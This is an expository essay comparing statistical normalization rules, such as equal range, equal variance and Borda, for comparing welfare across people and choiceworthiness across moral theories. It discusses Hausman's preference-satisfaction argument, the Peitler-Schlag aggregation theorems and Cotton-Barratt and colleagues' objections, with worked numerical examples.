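# Normalizing welfare across individuals and value across moral theories: what carries over between the two problems

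## Two comparison problems and the rules proposed for both

Many decisions affect people who want different things, and one old answer is to choose the option that gives the greatest total welfare. Adding up welfare requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and there is no agreed way to construct one. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. A younger literature in ethics concerns someone who must act while unsure which moral theory is true. That person also faces conflicting rankings of the same options, and has no obvious common scale for comparing how much is at stake according to each theory. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

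The two problems have the same mathematical form, and writers on both have proposed the same family of solutions, which rescale every ranking so that some statistic, such as the distance from worst to best, is equal across rankings. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) named this family and studied its members together in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

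### What a utility function leaves open

A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent one individual's preferences. If it also represents preferences over gambles, the numbers reflect the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and can choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. They take B when p is close to 0 and the lottery when p is close to 1, and at some value in between they find the two equally attractive. If that value is 0.3, B lies three tenths of the way up from C to A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that when preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, every option has a definite place on such a scale.

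The procedure does not determine which numbers to give A and C. The values 10, 3 and 0 for A, B and C represent these preferences, but so do 1, 0.3 and 0, and so do 60, 53 and 50. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Every such change preserves the ratio between two differences. In all three versions, for example, the step from C to B is 0.3 of the step from C to A. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. But there is a formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, whereas two people's preferences provide no formula for converting between their utilities. To borrow an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the two utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

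This means that simply adding people's utilities can't settle which option is better. Suppose one person's utility is 1 higher under B than under A, and another's is 7 higher under A than under B. A has the larger total. Multiplying the first person's utilities by 10 leaves that person's preferences unchanged but gives B the larger total. Shifting the zero point doesn't affect the ranking if the same people exist under every option, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. A sum over a fixed population therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero point. If the options differ in who exists, the zero point matters too.

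The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual preferences and the social preference all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and society shares any preference that everyone holds, then the social ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights depend on which of the many equivalent utility functions represents each person, so doubling someone's utility numbers halves that person's weight. The ratio of two people's weights acts as an exchange rate between their utilities. The theorem does not determine this rate, as Karni and Weymark (2024) point out in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, so it does not solve the comparison problem.

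The expected utility axioms constrain only how a person ranks lotteries, and Amartya Sen and Weymark have both objected that nothing in them makes the resulting numbers a measure of how much a person gains or loses. Karni and Weymark accept that only a normative judgment can justify reading the numbers this way, and they make that judgment. All the rules below except the Borda score depend on a similar judgment, because they treat differences in the numbers as meaningful within each person before trying to compare them between people.

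### The same gap between moral theories

Call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to one moral theory, its choiceworthiness. Call a person's degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1, their credence in it, with credences in rival theories summing to 1. The most widely discussed proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option x, multiply its choiceworthiness according to each theory by the credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest sum:

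EC(x) = c₁·CW₁(x) + c₂·CW₂(x) + … + cₙ·CWₙ(x)

The proposal is appealing because it takes account of stakes as well as probabilities. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine someone who has 51 per cent credence in one theory and 49 per cent in another, and who must choose between two options. The first option is permissible according to the more likely theory and gravely wrong according to the other. The second is slightly wrong according to the more likely theory and permissible according to the other. Simply following the more likely theory means taking the first option, which they consider reckless. They argue more generally that people already weigh stakes against probabilities when unsure of the facts, and that it would be odd to switch methods when the uncertainty is moral. Someone may not even know which kind of uncertainty they have. A person wondering whether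 a chicken counts as a person in the morally relevant sense could be unsure what chickens experience or which experiences matter.

But "slightly" and "gravely" in that example compare amounts of wrongness across two theories, and it is not clear what justifies the comparison. A theory's choiceworthiness function, where it has one, is arbitrary in the same two respects as a person's utility function. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use two versions of utilitarianism to illustrate the problem. According to average utilitarianism, it is wrong to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, while according to total utilitarianism, it is wrong not to. Neither theory determines which wrong is greater, yet multiplying one theory's numbers by ten can reverse the result of the formula above. Several philosophers, including John Broome, have concluded that such comparisons are seldom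 or never possible, and such sceptics have taken this as a strong reason to reject the whole approach.

The two problems are similar enough to compare term by term. Here, "party" means an individual or a theory, whichever the sum runs over.

| | Several people | Several moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Individual | Theory |
| Party's function | Utility | Choiceworthiness |
| Weight | Equal for each head | Credence in the theory |
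| What the sum gives | Total utility | Expected choiceworthiness |
| What is missing | A common unit between individuals | A common unit between theories |

MacAskill and colleagues, who draw up a similar table, note two ways in which the analogy is imperfect. First, people get equal weights, but theories almost never do. This is easy to accommodate, since voting bodies with unequal votes have the same structure. Second, theories differ in how much information they contain. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help, but that asking which gap is larger makes no sense within it. A morally uncertain person may have credence in both a theory like that and a fully numerical one, whereas social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences, generally assume that everyone's preferences come with the same kind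 of information.

### The rules

Statistical normalization supplies the missing unit by dividing each party's function by some measure of its own spread. With uᵢ for party i's function, wᵢ for its weight and sᵢ for the chosen statistic, every option receives the score

S(x) = w₁·u₁(x)/s₁ + w₂·u₂(x)/s₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ(x)/sₙ

and the option with the highest score wins. The division cancels the arbitrary unit: multiply a party's function by ten and its statistic also grows tenfold. The rules differ only in the choice of s. For a party with function u over a finite list of options:

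- Equal range, or the zero-one rule: s = max u − min u. If one also subtracts the minimum, the party's worst option stands at 0 and its best at 1.
- Max-mean: s = max u − mean u.
- Mean-min: s = mean u − min u.
- Equal variance: s is the standard deviation of u, the square root of the average of (u(x) − mean u)² over the options.
- Mean absolute difference: s is the average of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of different options.
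- Mean absolute deviation from the median: s is the average of |u(x) − median u| over the options.

A party indifferent between all the options has a spread of zero, and dividing by zero is undefined. The usual remedy is to leave its function unchanged, which is harmless because a flat function cannot affect the choice.

The Borda score instead uses only the order of the options, ignoring the sizes of the gaps between them. For each party, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, with ties counting for neither. The option's total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the party's weight. Because the score needs no numerical information beyond the ranking, it can be used even for theories that only rank options, as Kant's may do.

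The zero-one rule is the oldest of the statistical rules. John Isbell proposed it for persons in 1959, and Dhillon and Mertens later derived it from axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which gave the resulting theory its name. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of individual utilities after equal-range normalization. Ted Lockhart proposed the counterpart for moral theories, the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories", in his 2000 book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

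The people who introduced max-mean and mean-min were not recommending them. Sen, writing about comparisons between people in 1970, argued that the zero-one rule had no special claim to fairness, since one could just as well give the worst alternative 0 and make the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. With the minimum at zero, the sum is the number of options times the distance from minimum to mean, so for a fixed number of options this is the mean-min rule. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, similarly objected that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary, and asked why one should not equalize the distance from mean to maximum instead.

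Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed the remaining three statistical rules, which they present as new, and they favour equal variance. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda devised the Borda score for elections. MacAskill applied it to moral theories, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend it for theories that only rank options.

Someone might adopt one of these rules for any of three reasons, and only the first requires believing that the rule uncovers a fact. They might think that everyone's best outcomes really are equally good and everyone's worst outcomes equally bad. They might think that some people's preferences are far stronger than others' but that fairness requires scaling them down before adding. Or they might deny that there is any fact about how the parties compare and still want a workable scale, as in elections where each voter scores the candidates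 from 0 to 10. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish these three aims for both theories and persons and do not choose between them.

### One example, read twice

Two people are choosing a flat to share from a list of five, A to E. The first has a dog and cares only whether the landlord allows it, as the landlords of B and C do. The second has more graded views about location.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
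|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Only A and B are serious candidates. C is no better than B for the first person and worse for the second, and the same is true of D and E compared with A. C, D and E still matter because each party's mean, spread and ranking include them.

Equal range divides the first row by 1 and the second by 10. A then scores 0 + 1 = 1.0 and B scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the pair should take B. Equal variance divides by the standard deviations, about 0.49 and 3.26. A scores 0 + 3.07 = 3.07 and B scores 2.04 + 0.92 = 2.96, so they should take A. On the Borda score, A gets −2 from the first person (nothing below it, two options above) and +4 from the second, for a total of 2. B gets +3 and −2, for a total of 1, and A wins again. The full set of results looks like this:

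| Rule | s for party 1 | s for party 2 | Ratio of party 2's s to party 1's | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-min | 0.40 | 4.60 | 11.5 | 2.17 | 3.15 | B |
| Equal range | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |
| Max-mean | 0.60 | 5.40 | 9.0 | 1.85 | 2.22 | B |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.60 | 4.40 | 7.3 | 2.27 | 2.35 | B |
| Equal variance | 0.49 | 3.26 | 6.7 | 3.07 | 2.96 | A |
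| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.40 | 2.40 | 6.0 | 4.17 | 3.75 | A |
| Borda | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | A |

The ratio column explains the pattern. When B is replaced by A, the first person loses 1 unit and the second gains 7, each on their own scale. A wins under a statistical rule exactly when the rule treats fewer than 7 of the second person's units as equal to 1 of the first's. The dog owner's values are all at the two ends of the scale, so their standard deviation is nearly as large as their range allows. The other person's values cluster towards the middle. Equal variance adjusts for this difference by shrinking the dog owner's scale relative to the other person's, but equal range does not.

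The same numbers can also represent two moral theories, each with credence 1/2. On the first theory, an option's value depends only on whether it keeps a certain promise, and only B and C keep it. On the second, it depends on how much good the option does. The credences halve every score in the table, so the winner under each rule stays the same. Under equal range, for example, B's expected choiceworthiness is 0.65 and A's is 0.5.

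The weights can also vary in the theory version, unlike under one vote per head. All seven rules select A when credence in the promise-keeping theory is below about 38 per cent, and B when it is above about 55 per cent. The choice of rule matters only between those values, at least for these numbers. Equal range switches from A to B at about 41 per cent, and equal variance at about 51 per cent.

### Narrow and broad normalization

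These calculations based each party's statistic on the five listed options. Choosing which options to include is a separate decision from choosing the rule. In Sen's terms, narrow normalization uses only the options available in the decision at hand, as Lockhart's principle does, while broad normalization uses all the options that the decision-maker might face.

Suppose that C, D and E go to other tenants, leaving A and B. Under narrow normalization, each person now has one better and one worse option, and every rule on the list gives the two people equal and opposite gaps, so A and B tie. Under broad normalization, if the original five options represent everything the two people might have faced, the divisors stay the same, so equal range still favours B and equal variance still favours A.

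The simplest broad method pools all possible options into one list, as here. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate the statistic for each set of options one might face and then average the results, weighting each set by its probability before any evidence came in. Both this averaging and the variance itself require deciding how much each option counts, since splitting one flat into two near-identical listings would change every statistic above except the range.

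Experts disagree about which version to use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favor broad normalization. But in a book published the same year with Krister Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord favor narrow normalization, though they write that they "are not confident".

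## The case for giving everyone the same range

Most defenders of equal range have appealed to fairness. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons computer scientists give for putting utilities on a common scale before adding them. Normalization gives each voter something like one vote, and it stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. But these reasons support normalization in general, and much of the work Aziz surveys makes each person's utilities add up to 1 instead of equalizing their ranges. Two other arguments support equal range specifically, one based on a theory of what welfare is and the other on axioms about how a society should combine preferences.

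### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman published the first argument in the journal *Mind* in 1995. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo 2026) gives a machine-written summary of the article, and Hausman has called the summary accurate. The argument concerns the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which holds that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. On Hausman's literal reading of the theory, utility is only an index of where someone stands in their own preference ranking, not a substance that one person could have more of than another. Comparing Ira's welfare with Jill's therefore means comparing how high Ira stands in his ranking with how high Jill stands in hers.

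If the rankings contain only order, Ira and Jill can be compared when both are at the top or both at the bottom, but there is no good way to compare positions in between. Counting the options below each of them won't work, because the count depends on how finely one divides the options. And once the options include lotteries, infinitely many lie above and below any middle position.

Preferences over gambles help us compare people's welfare if each person's utility function is bounded, meaning that it has a highest and a lowest value. (Without bounds, everyone is infinitely far from both ends.) Suppose these preferences place Jill's present life 0.7 of the way from the worst outcome she has conceived of to the best, and Ira's 0.4 of the way up his own scale. If the tops of the two scales represent the same level of welfare, and so do the bottoms, Jill is better off than Ira.

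Hausman argues that if welfare is preference satisfaction, the bottom of everyone's ranking must be at the same level of welfare, and so must the top. At the bottom, a person's preferences are not satisfied at all. If Ira and Jill are both there, neither can have less preference satisfaction than the other. Anyone who thinks Jill might be worse off than Ira there must be relying on some other idea of welfare. The same reasoning applies to the top.

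He supports this with a second argument. Suppose Jill and Ira are both at the top of their own preference rankings, and someone claims that Jill is worse off. Now let Jill's preferences change until they match Ira's, while she remains at the top. Her welfare has not changed, because her preferences were fully satisfied before and still are. But she now occupies the same place in the same ranking as Ira, so she must be as well off as he is, which means her welfare has risen. The contradiction can be avoided only if the two were equally well off from the start.

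This argument gives the zero-one rule without any premise about fairness. In Hausman's version, the range covers everything a person has conceived of. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, restates the argument in terms of choice. If facts about what people would choose are all that matter, nothing could justify assigning one person more welfare at their best option than another person has at theirs.

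Hausman does not recommend the rule, however. He thinks its results are morally unacceptable and that almost every moral view needs acceptable comparisons of welfare. He concludes that welfare is not preference satisfaction, since otherwise almost every moral view would fail.

### Objections and replies

The economist Peter Hammond imagined a policy that brings everyone to 90 per cent of their maximum. An undemanding person needs little to get there and a greedy person needs a great deal, so most of the resources go to the greedy. Hausman agrees that this is unfair but blames the preference theory, not the rule that gives everyone the same range. John Rawls worried about the opposite effect when society maximizes total utility. People with simple desires need few resources to move up their scales, so a society could raise the total by teaching everyone to want little. Rawls also objected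 that the rule gives everyone a similar capacity for satisfaction. Hausman replies that Rawls mistakenly treats satisfaction as a feeling. If welfare is only the match between the world and a person's preferences, someone whose modest desires are all met is as well off as anyone can be. Hausman thinks people who find that absurd should give up the preference theory.

Hausman argues that Sen's rival scale, on which each person's utilities add up to 1, does not measure how far anyone's preferences are satisfied. On this scale, one person might value three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another might value them at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. When each gets a top option, the first person scores 1 and the second only 0.5, although both have everything they want. Sen also argued that some people have less capacity for satisfaction, but Hausman replies that this presupposes that utility is more than an index of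 preference. James Griffin thought the rule of giving everyone the same range was false, because people do not all reach the same peaks and valleys. Hausman again replies that speaking of higher peaks brings in some measure of height besides preference satisfaction.

These replies protect the inference from the preference theory to the rule by accepting nearly every counterexample. Sevilla adds another, in which two people are each at their best option and the rule counts them as equally well off, though one is depressed and the other is happy. Grilo objects that moving one bacterium from its worst state to its best would count for as much as doing the same for a human. David Mathers replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences of a morally relevant kind. Anyone who already believes that feelings matter in themselves, or that some beings have more at stake than others, gets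 no reason from Hausman to adopt equal range.

It is less clear whether the inference holds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the zero-one rule is not the only one possible, since other normalizations exist. That alone does not answer Hausman, who claims that only the zero-one rule measures the degree of satisfaction. In the flat-sharing example, equal variance makes the step from worst to best worth about 2.04 for the dog owner and 3.07 for the other person. If welfare is just preference satisfaction, it is hard to see why going from no satisfaction to full satisfaction should be worth more to one of them.

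A better objection is to the premise that a preference has no strength apart from its place in a ranking. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) class Hausman's rule with proposals that derive interpersonal comparisons from the structure of each person's ranking. They also describe a little-explored alternative, on which it is a basic fact that one person wants something more strongly than another does. If there are such facts, two people whose preferences are wholly unsatisfied could still differ in how much they are missing. Greaves and Lederman leave both approaches open but argue against a third, which uses people's preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Hausman also rejects this third approach, because he thinks whether Ira is better off than Jill should not depend on what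 bystanders prefer.

Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. She also attacks the step from the rule's unfairness to the rejection of the preference theory, which assumes that a conception of welfare is untenable unless it allows ethically acceptable comparisons. She argues that this assumption would also threaten other plausible conceptions of the good. Hausman could reply that rival theories have more grounds for comparing people. A hedonist, for example, can compare them by the similarity of their brain states, as Greaves and Lederman point out. But having a way to compare people doesn't guarantee fair results. A policy of maximizing pleasure may give most resources to whoever enjoys them most, and a hedonist would blame the policy for the unfairness, not the measure of pleasure. A preference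 theorist can say the same about Hammond's 90 per cent policy. This seems a good reply to Hammond, but it doesn't address Sevilla's case of the depressed person, where the comparison itself looks wrong.

### Theorems that fix the weights

The second argument for equal range needs no theory of welfare. Several economists have added axioms that fix the weights Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, and each set of axioms leads to relative utilitarianism. Karni (1998) and Segal (2000) used one fixed set of individual preferences. Dhillon and Mertens, and later Börgers and Choo (2017), used axioms about how the social ranking should respond when individual preferences change. Börgers and Choo's conditions concern the rate at which a planner trades one person's normalized utility for another's.

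Dhillon and Mertens started from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of the 1950s. Arrow proved that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, having no dictator, and satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this last condition, the choice from a set of options cannot depend on how people rank anything outside that set. Dhillon and Mertens avoided Arrow's result by weakening the independence condition so that it covers only redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for every person.

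Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, try to stay as close to Arrow as possible. They point out that, besides his stated axioms, Arrow assumed that the social ranking of two options does not depend on which other options are available. They think this assumption and the independence axiom both exclude information that can matter.

They use an example from David Pearce against independence. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000 each. The fifth prefers y, which would cure that child's fatal illness. The preferences between x and y alone favour x by four to one. To see how little the four have at stake, one has to know how they rank their own deaths, even though neither option would kill them. Their example against the unstated assumption comes from Sen: someone may decline the last apple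 in a basket but take one if there are two.

### The two theorems

Peitler and Schlag consider n people and a finite set A of possible alternatives. In any situation, only a menu S drawn from A is feasible. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the expected utility axioms. An aggregation rule takes the menu and everyone's preferences and returns a social ranking of lotteries over the menu. Three axioms appear in both theorems.

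- Rationality: the social ranking also obeys the expected utility axioms.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society, and if in addition someone strictly prefers x, society strictly prefers x.
- Anonymity: exchanging preferences among the people leaves the social ranking unchanged.

Two further axioms express Arrow's restrictions. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of the alternatives on a menu to depend only on preferences over those alternatives. Menu independence requires the ranking of the remaining alternatives to stay the same when others are removed from the menu. No rule satisfies both of these axioms and the earlier three.

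The weaker versions use a notion of comparability. An alternative is comparable relative to a set that does not contain it if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. The lottery may differ from person to person, so the condition amounts to saying that the alternative lies within everyone's range over the set. This gives two more axioms:

- Menu independence of comparable alternatives: removing alternatives from the menu does not change the ranking of those that remain, provided that each removed alternative is comparable relative to the remaining ones.
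- Independence of irrelevant comparable alternatives: take a group of alternatives outside the menu, each comparable relative to everything in A outside the group. Changing people's preferences about the group does not change the ranking of the menu, provided that preferences over everything else stay fixed and the group stays comparable.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose A contains at least 2n + 4 alternatives. An aggregation rule satisfies rationality, strong Pareto, anonymity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and menu independence of comparable alternatives if and only if, for every menu S and all individual preferences, the social ranking is the ranking by

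u₁ˢ(x) + u₂ˢ(x) + … + uₙˢ(x),

where uᵢˢ is person i's utility function scaled so that the worst alternative in S has value 0 and the best has value 1. A person indifferent between all the alternatives in S gets 0 throughout.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose again that A contains at least 2n + 4 alternatives. An aggregation rule satisfies rationality, strong Pareto, anonymity, menu independence, and independence of irrelevant comparable alternatives if and only if, for every menu and all individual preferences, the social ranking is the ranking by

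u₁ᴬ(x) + u₂ᴬ(x) + … + uₙᴬ(x),

where the worst and best alternatives in the whole of A now have the values 0 and 1.

The first theorem yields narrow equal range and the second broad equal range. Harsanyi's theorem already gives a weighted sum, and both proofs use the same idea to show that the weights are equal. If a menu has one special alternative for each person, which is best for that person and worst for everyone else, the total for each special alternative is just that person's weight. Anonymity, together with the other axioms, makes society indifferent between the special alternatives, so the weights are equal. One can add special alternatives to other menus without going outside anyone's range, and the comparability axioms then extend the equal weights to those menus.

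The construction requires at least 2n + 4 alternatives because it has to include the special ones. Peitler and Schlag show that other rules satisfy the axioms when A has fewer than 2n + 1 alternatives. In that case, every alternative can be some person's unique best or worst, so none is comparable relative to the rest. The cases from 2n + 1 to 2n + 3 remain unsettled. These include two people choosing among five flats, if those flats are the only possible alternatives.

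The two rules can give very different results. On Pearce's menu of x and y, the rule of Theorem 1 gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, so the fifth child dies so that the other four can each have an extra toy. The rule of Theorem 2 also includes the possible deaths of the other four, so the loss of one toy is a tiny fraction of each child's range, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first, narrower rule for bargaining, where fairness depends on what is achievable, and the second, broader rule for public policy.

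They also work through a policy case in which a monopolist sells to students and adults. If it may charge them different prices, consumer surplus (the value to buyers above what they pay) is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults. A single price changes these to $2,500 and $80,000, which raises the total. As a share of the surplus each group would get if the good sold at cost, however, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. Broad equal range therefore favours separate prices if the groups are equally large, but the single price if students make up less than about 29 per cent of buyers.

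The theorems favor equal range over its rivals, but their comparability axioms come close to assuming that conclusion, since they make any alternative inside everyone's range irrelevant to the others. Equal variance depends on those alternatives. In the flat-sharing example, both people rate E exactly as they rate D, yet removing E switches the equal-variance choice from A to B. This looks like a serious defect, although an advocate of equal variance could give each option a weight and let duplicates share it. The weaker condition of redundancy would also rule out this reversal, but Peitler and Schlag show that redundancy and their other axioms together do not imply equal range. Dhillon and Mertens derive equal range from redundancy and a different set of conditions, including a technically demanding one about continuity.

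Equal range has a similar weakness at the ends of the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with observing that adding or deleting dominated alternatives can change its results. Flat C is such an alternative, since neither person prefers it to B. Removing C shrinks the second person's range over the list from 10 to 7 and turns B's victory under equal range into a tie. The axioms protect the ranking only from changes in the middle of people's scales.

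### The same rule for moral theories

Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories is narrow equal range applied to degrees of moral rightness. If a theory ranks all the actions in a situation equally, Lockhart counts them all as maximally right according to that theory. Peitler and Schlag score them 0 by convention, but this difference cannot affect the choice.

Hausman's argument does not carry over easily to moral theories. It works because the preference theory identifies welfare with a person's position in a ranking. Few people would identify the strength of the reasons for an option with its position in a theory's ranking. One theory's worst option might be a minor discourtesy, and another's a massacre. Anyone who says the two are equally wrong because both rank last must hold that the only thing to compare across theories is how well an option complies with each.

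The theorems carry over better, at least as mathematics. To allow for unequal credences, one can divide credence into equal blocks and treat each block as a person. Someone with 70 per cent credence in one theory and 30 per cent in another has ten blocks, seven for the first theory and three for the second. If the theories' choiceworthiness functions, u₁ and u₂, are normalized to the same range, adding them up across the blocks gives 7u₁ + 3u₂, which is ten times the expected choiceworthiness. Using a hundred blocks instead multiplies the sum by ten and leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

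Blocks that hold the same theory have identical preferences. According to Peitler and Schlag, Dhillon and Mertens leave out cases in which some individuals have identical or opposed preferences, so their theorem does not cover such blocks. Peitler and Schlag's two theorems cover identical preferences, but they require 24 possible alternatives for ten blocks and 204 for the hundred blocks needed to represent a credence of 1 per cent. This demand is mild because the alternatives only have to be possible, and the menu can still contain just two. Peitler and Schlag also extend both theorems to infinite sets of alternatives, provided every person has a best and a worst alternative in the set, which excludes unbounded theories.

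One can also keep each theory whole and drop anonymity. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends Dhillon and Mertens's result to people who disagree about probabilities as well as values. Without anonymity, Brandl's other axioms yield a weighted sum of equal-range utilities, where each agent has a fixed positive weight and the weights may differ. Credences could serve as the weights. The axioms don't require this, whereas the blocks build it in.

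Anonymity is harmless for blocks of credence, since it makes no difference which block is labelled first. The doubtful assumption in these theorems is that an aggregation rule needs only each party's ranking of lotteries. If two theories agree on every ranking, the rule must treat them alike, even if the reasons for action are a thousand times stronger according to one than according to the other. Anyone who thinks such a difference is possible will reject the framework, whatever they think of the axioms. Similarly, someone who shares Griffin's view that some people's peaks of welfare are higher than others' will say that the rankings leave out relevant facts about people.

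### A lie against ten billion lives

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise an objection to equal range in particular. In their example, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that says lying is absolutely wrong and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism with bounded value. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is as good as ten billion happy lives, and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

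Normalize both theories over all the options she might ever face. According to the absolutist theory, a lie is as wrong as anything can be, so telling one drops her from 1 to 0. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is worth 20 billion happy lives. Saving a family of four moves her up that range by 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002. The lie therefore gains about 0.0000000002 in expected choiceworthiness and loses 0.01, so she should tell the murderer the truth. The number of lives a lie would have to save depends on her credence in the ban:

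| Credence in the absolute ban | Lives that one lie must save |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.2 billion |
| 1 per cent | 202 million |
| 0.01 per cent | 2 million |
| 0.000001 per cent | 200 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this incredible, and it is hard to disagree. They attribute the result to how the two theories distribute options. The absolutist theory places almost all options at the top or bottom of its scale, while the utilitarian theory places nearly all the options anyone will ever face close together near the middle, with only a few remote possibilities stretching its range. The equal-range method uses only the ends of each scale, so the ban on lying nearly always prevails when lying is at issue.

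A defender could say that the example makes the absolutist theory too crude. A more realistic version would place torture and murder far below lying, so a lie would use up only part of the range. But even if a lie took up just a thousandth of the range, at 1 per cent credence in the theory it would still have to save about 202,000 people to be permitted. The defender could add that equal range at least limits the influence of an absolute ban. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a near-absolutist theory on which only a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could justify a lie. If one measures that theory and utilitarianism in a common unit of lives saved, a credence of 0.0001 per cent in it is enough to forbid lies that would save billions. With the same credence in an absolute ban, equal range requires a lie to save about 20,000 lives. This is much better than the common unit's result,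 but it still rules out lying to save Sophie's family.

A similar objection applies to people. Suppose one of a hundred neighbours cares only about the colour of a fence, while the others' preferences range from torture to bliss. Under broad equal range, giving the first neighbour the right colour outweighs a loss to each of the other 99 of up to about 1 per cent of their range, which could be a serious illness. Hausman's preference theorist has to accept this, since the first neighbour goes from wholly unsatisfied to wholly satisfied. The case seems less pressing than Sophie's mainly because few people are like that neighbour, whereas many moral theories simply divide actions into the forbidden and the permitted.

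Lockhart's own principle gives Sophie the answer she wants, because it is narrow. With only two options, lying and telling the truth, each theory's full range is at stake, so lying scores 0.99 and telling the truth 0.01. But suppose a third option, which involves no lie, would kill 400 strangers and leave her family to die. It is as good as telling the truth under the ban and far worse under utilitarianism, so she has no reason to choose it. Yet adding it widens the utilitarian range from 4 lives to 404. Saving her family is now worth slightly less than 1 per cent of that range, so Lockhart's principle implies that she should not lie.

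## The case for giving everyone the same variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude from Sophie's case that the range is a bad measure of spread, not that scaling parties by their own spread is a mistake. Their standard is equal say, the principle that parties of equal weight should have equal influence on the decision. They argue from examples, and then from two mathematical derivations, that the way to give parties equal say is to equalize their variance, though one can doubt that a moral theory has any claim to equal influence.

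### Four shapes of theory

The examples are theories that distribute options differently along their scales. In a bipolar theory, options cluster at two levels. One example is a view that forbids violating rights, permits everything else, and assigns nearly equal value to the options within each group. In an outlier theory, nearly all options lie close together, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad, as in Sophie's bounded utilitarianism. A top-heavy theory puts most options near the top and a few far below, while a bottom-heavy theory does the reverse.

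To compare how the rules treat these shapes, suppose each theory scores ten options from 0 to 1. The bipolar theory puts five options at 0 and five at 1. The outlier theory puts one at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. The top-heavy theory puts one at 0 and nine at 1, and the bottom-heavy theory puts nine at 0 and one at 1. The table gives the distance between each theory's worst and best options after normalization, as a multiple of the bipolar theory's distance.

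| Rule | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Mean-min | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Equal variance | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Max-mean gives the top-heavy theory nine times the scale of its mirror image, and mean-min does the opposite. This asymmetry rules out both unless rare disasters should be treated differently from rare triumphs. Equal range treats the mirror images alike but gives the bipolar and outlier theories equally long scales, which is why the ban on lying prevailed in Sophie's case. The other three rules shorten the bipolar scale relative to the outlier scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not think we can choose among those three by intuition.

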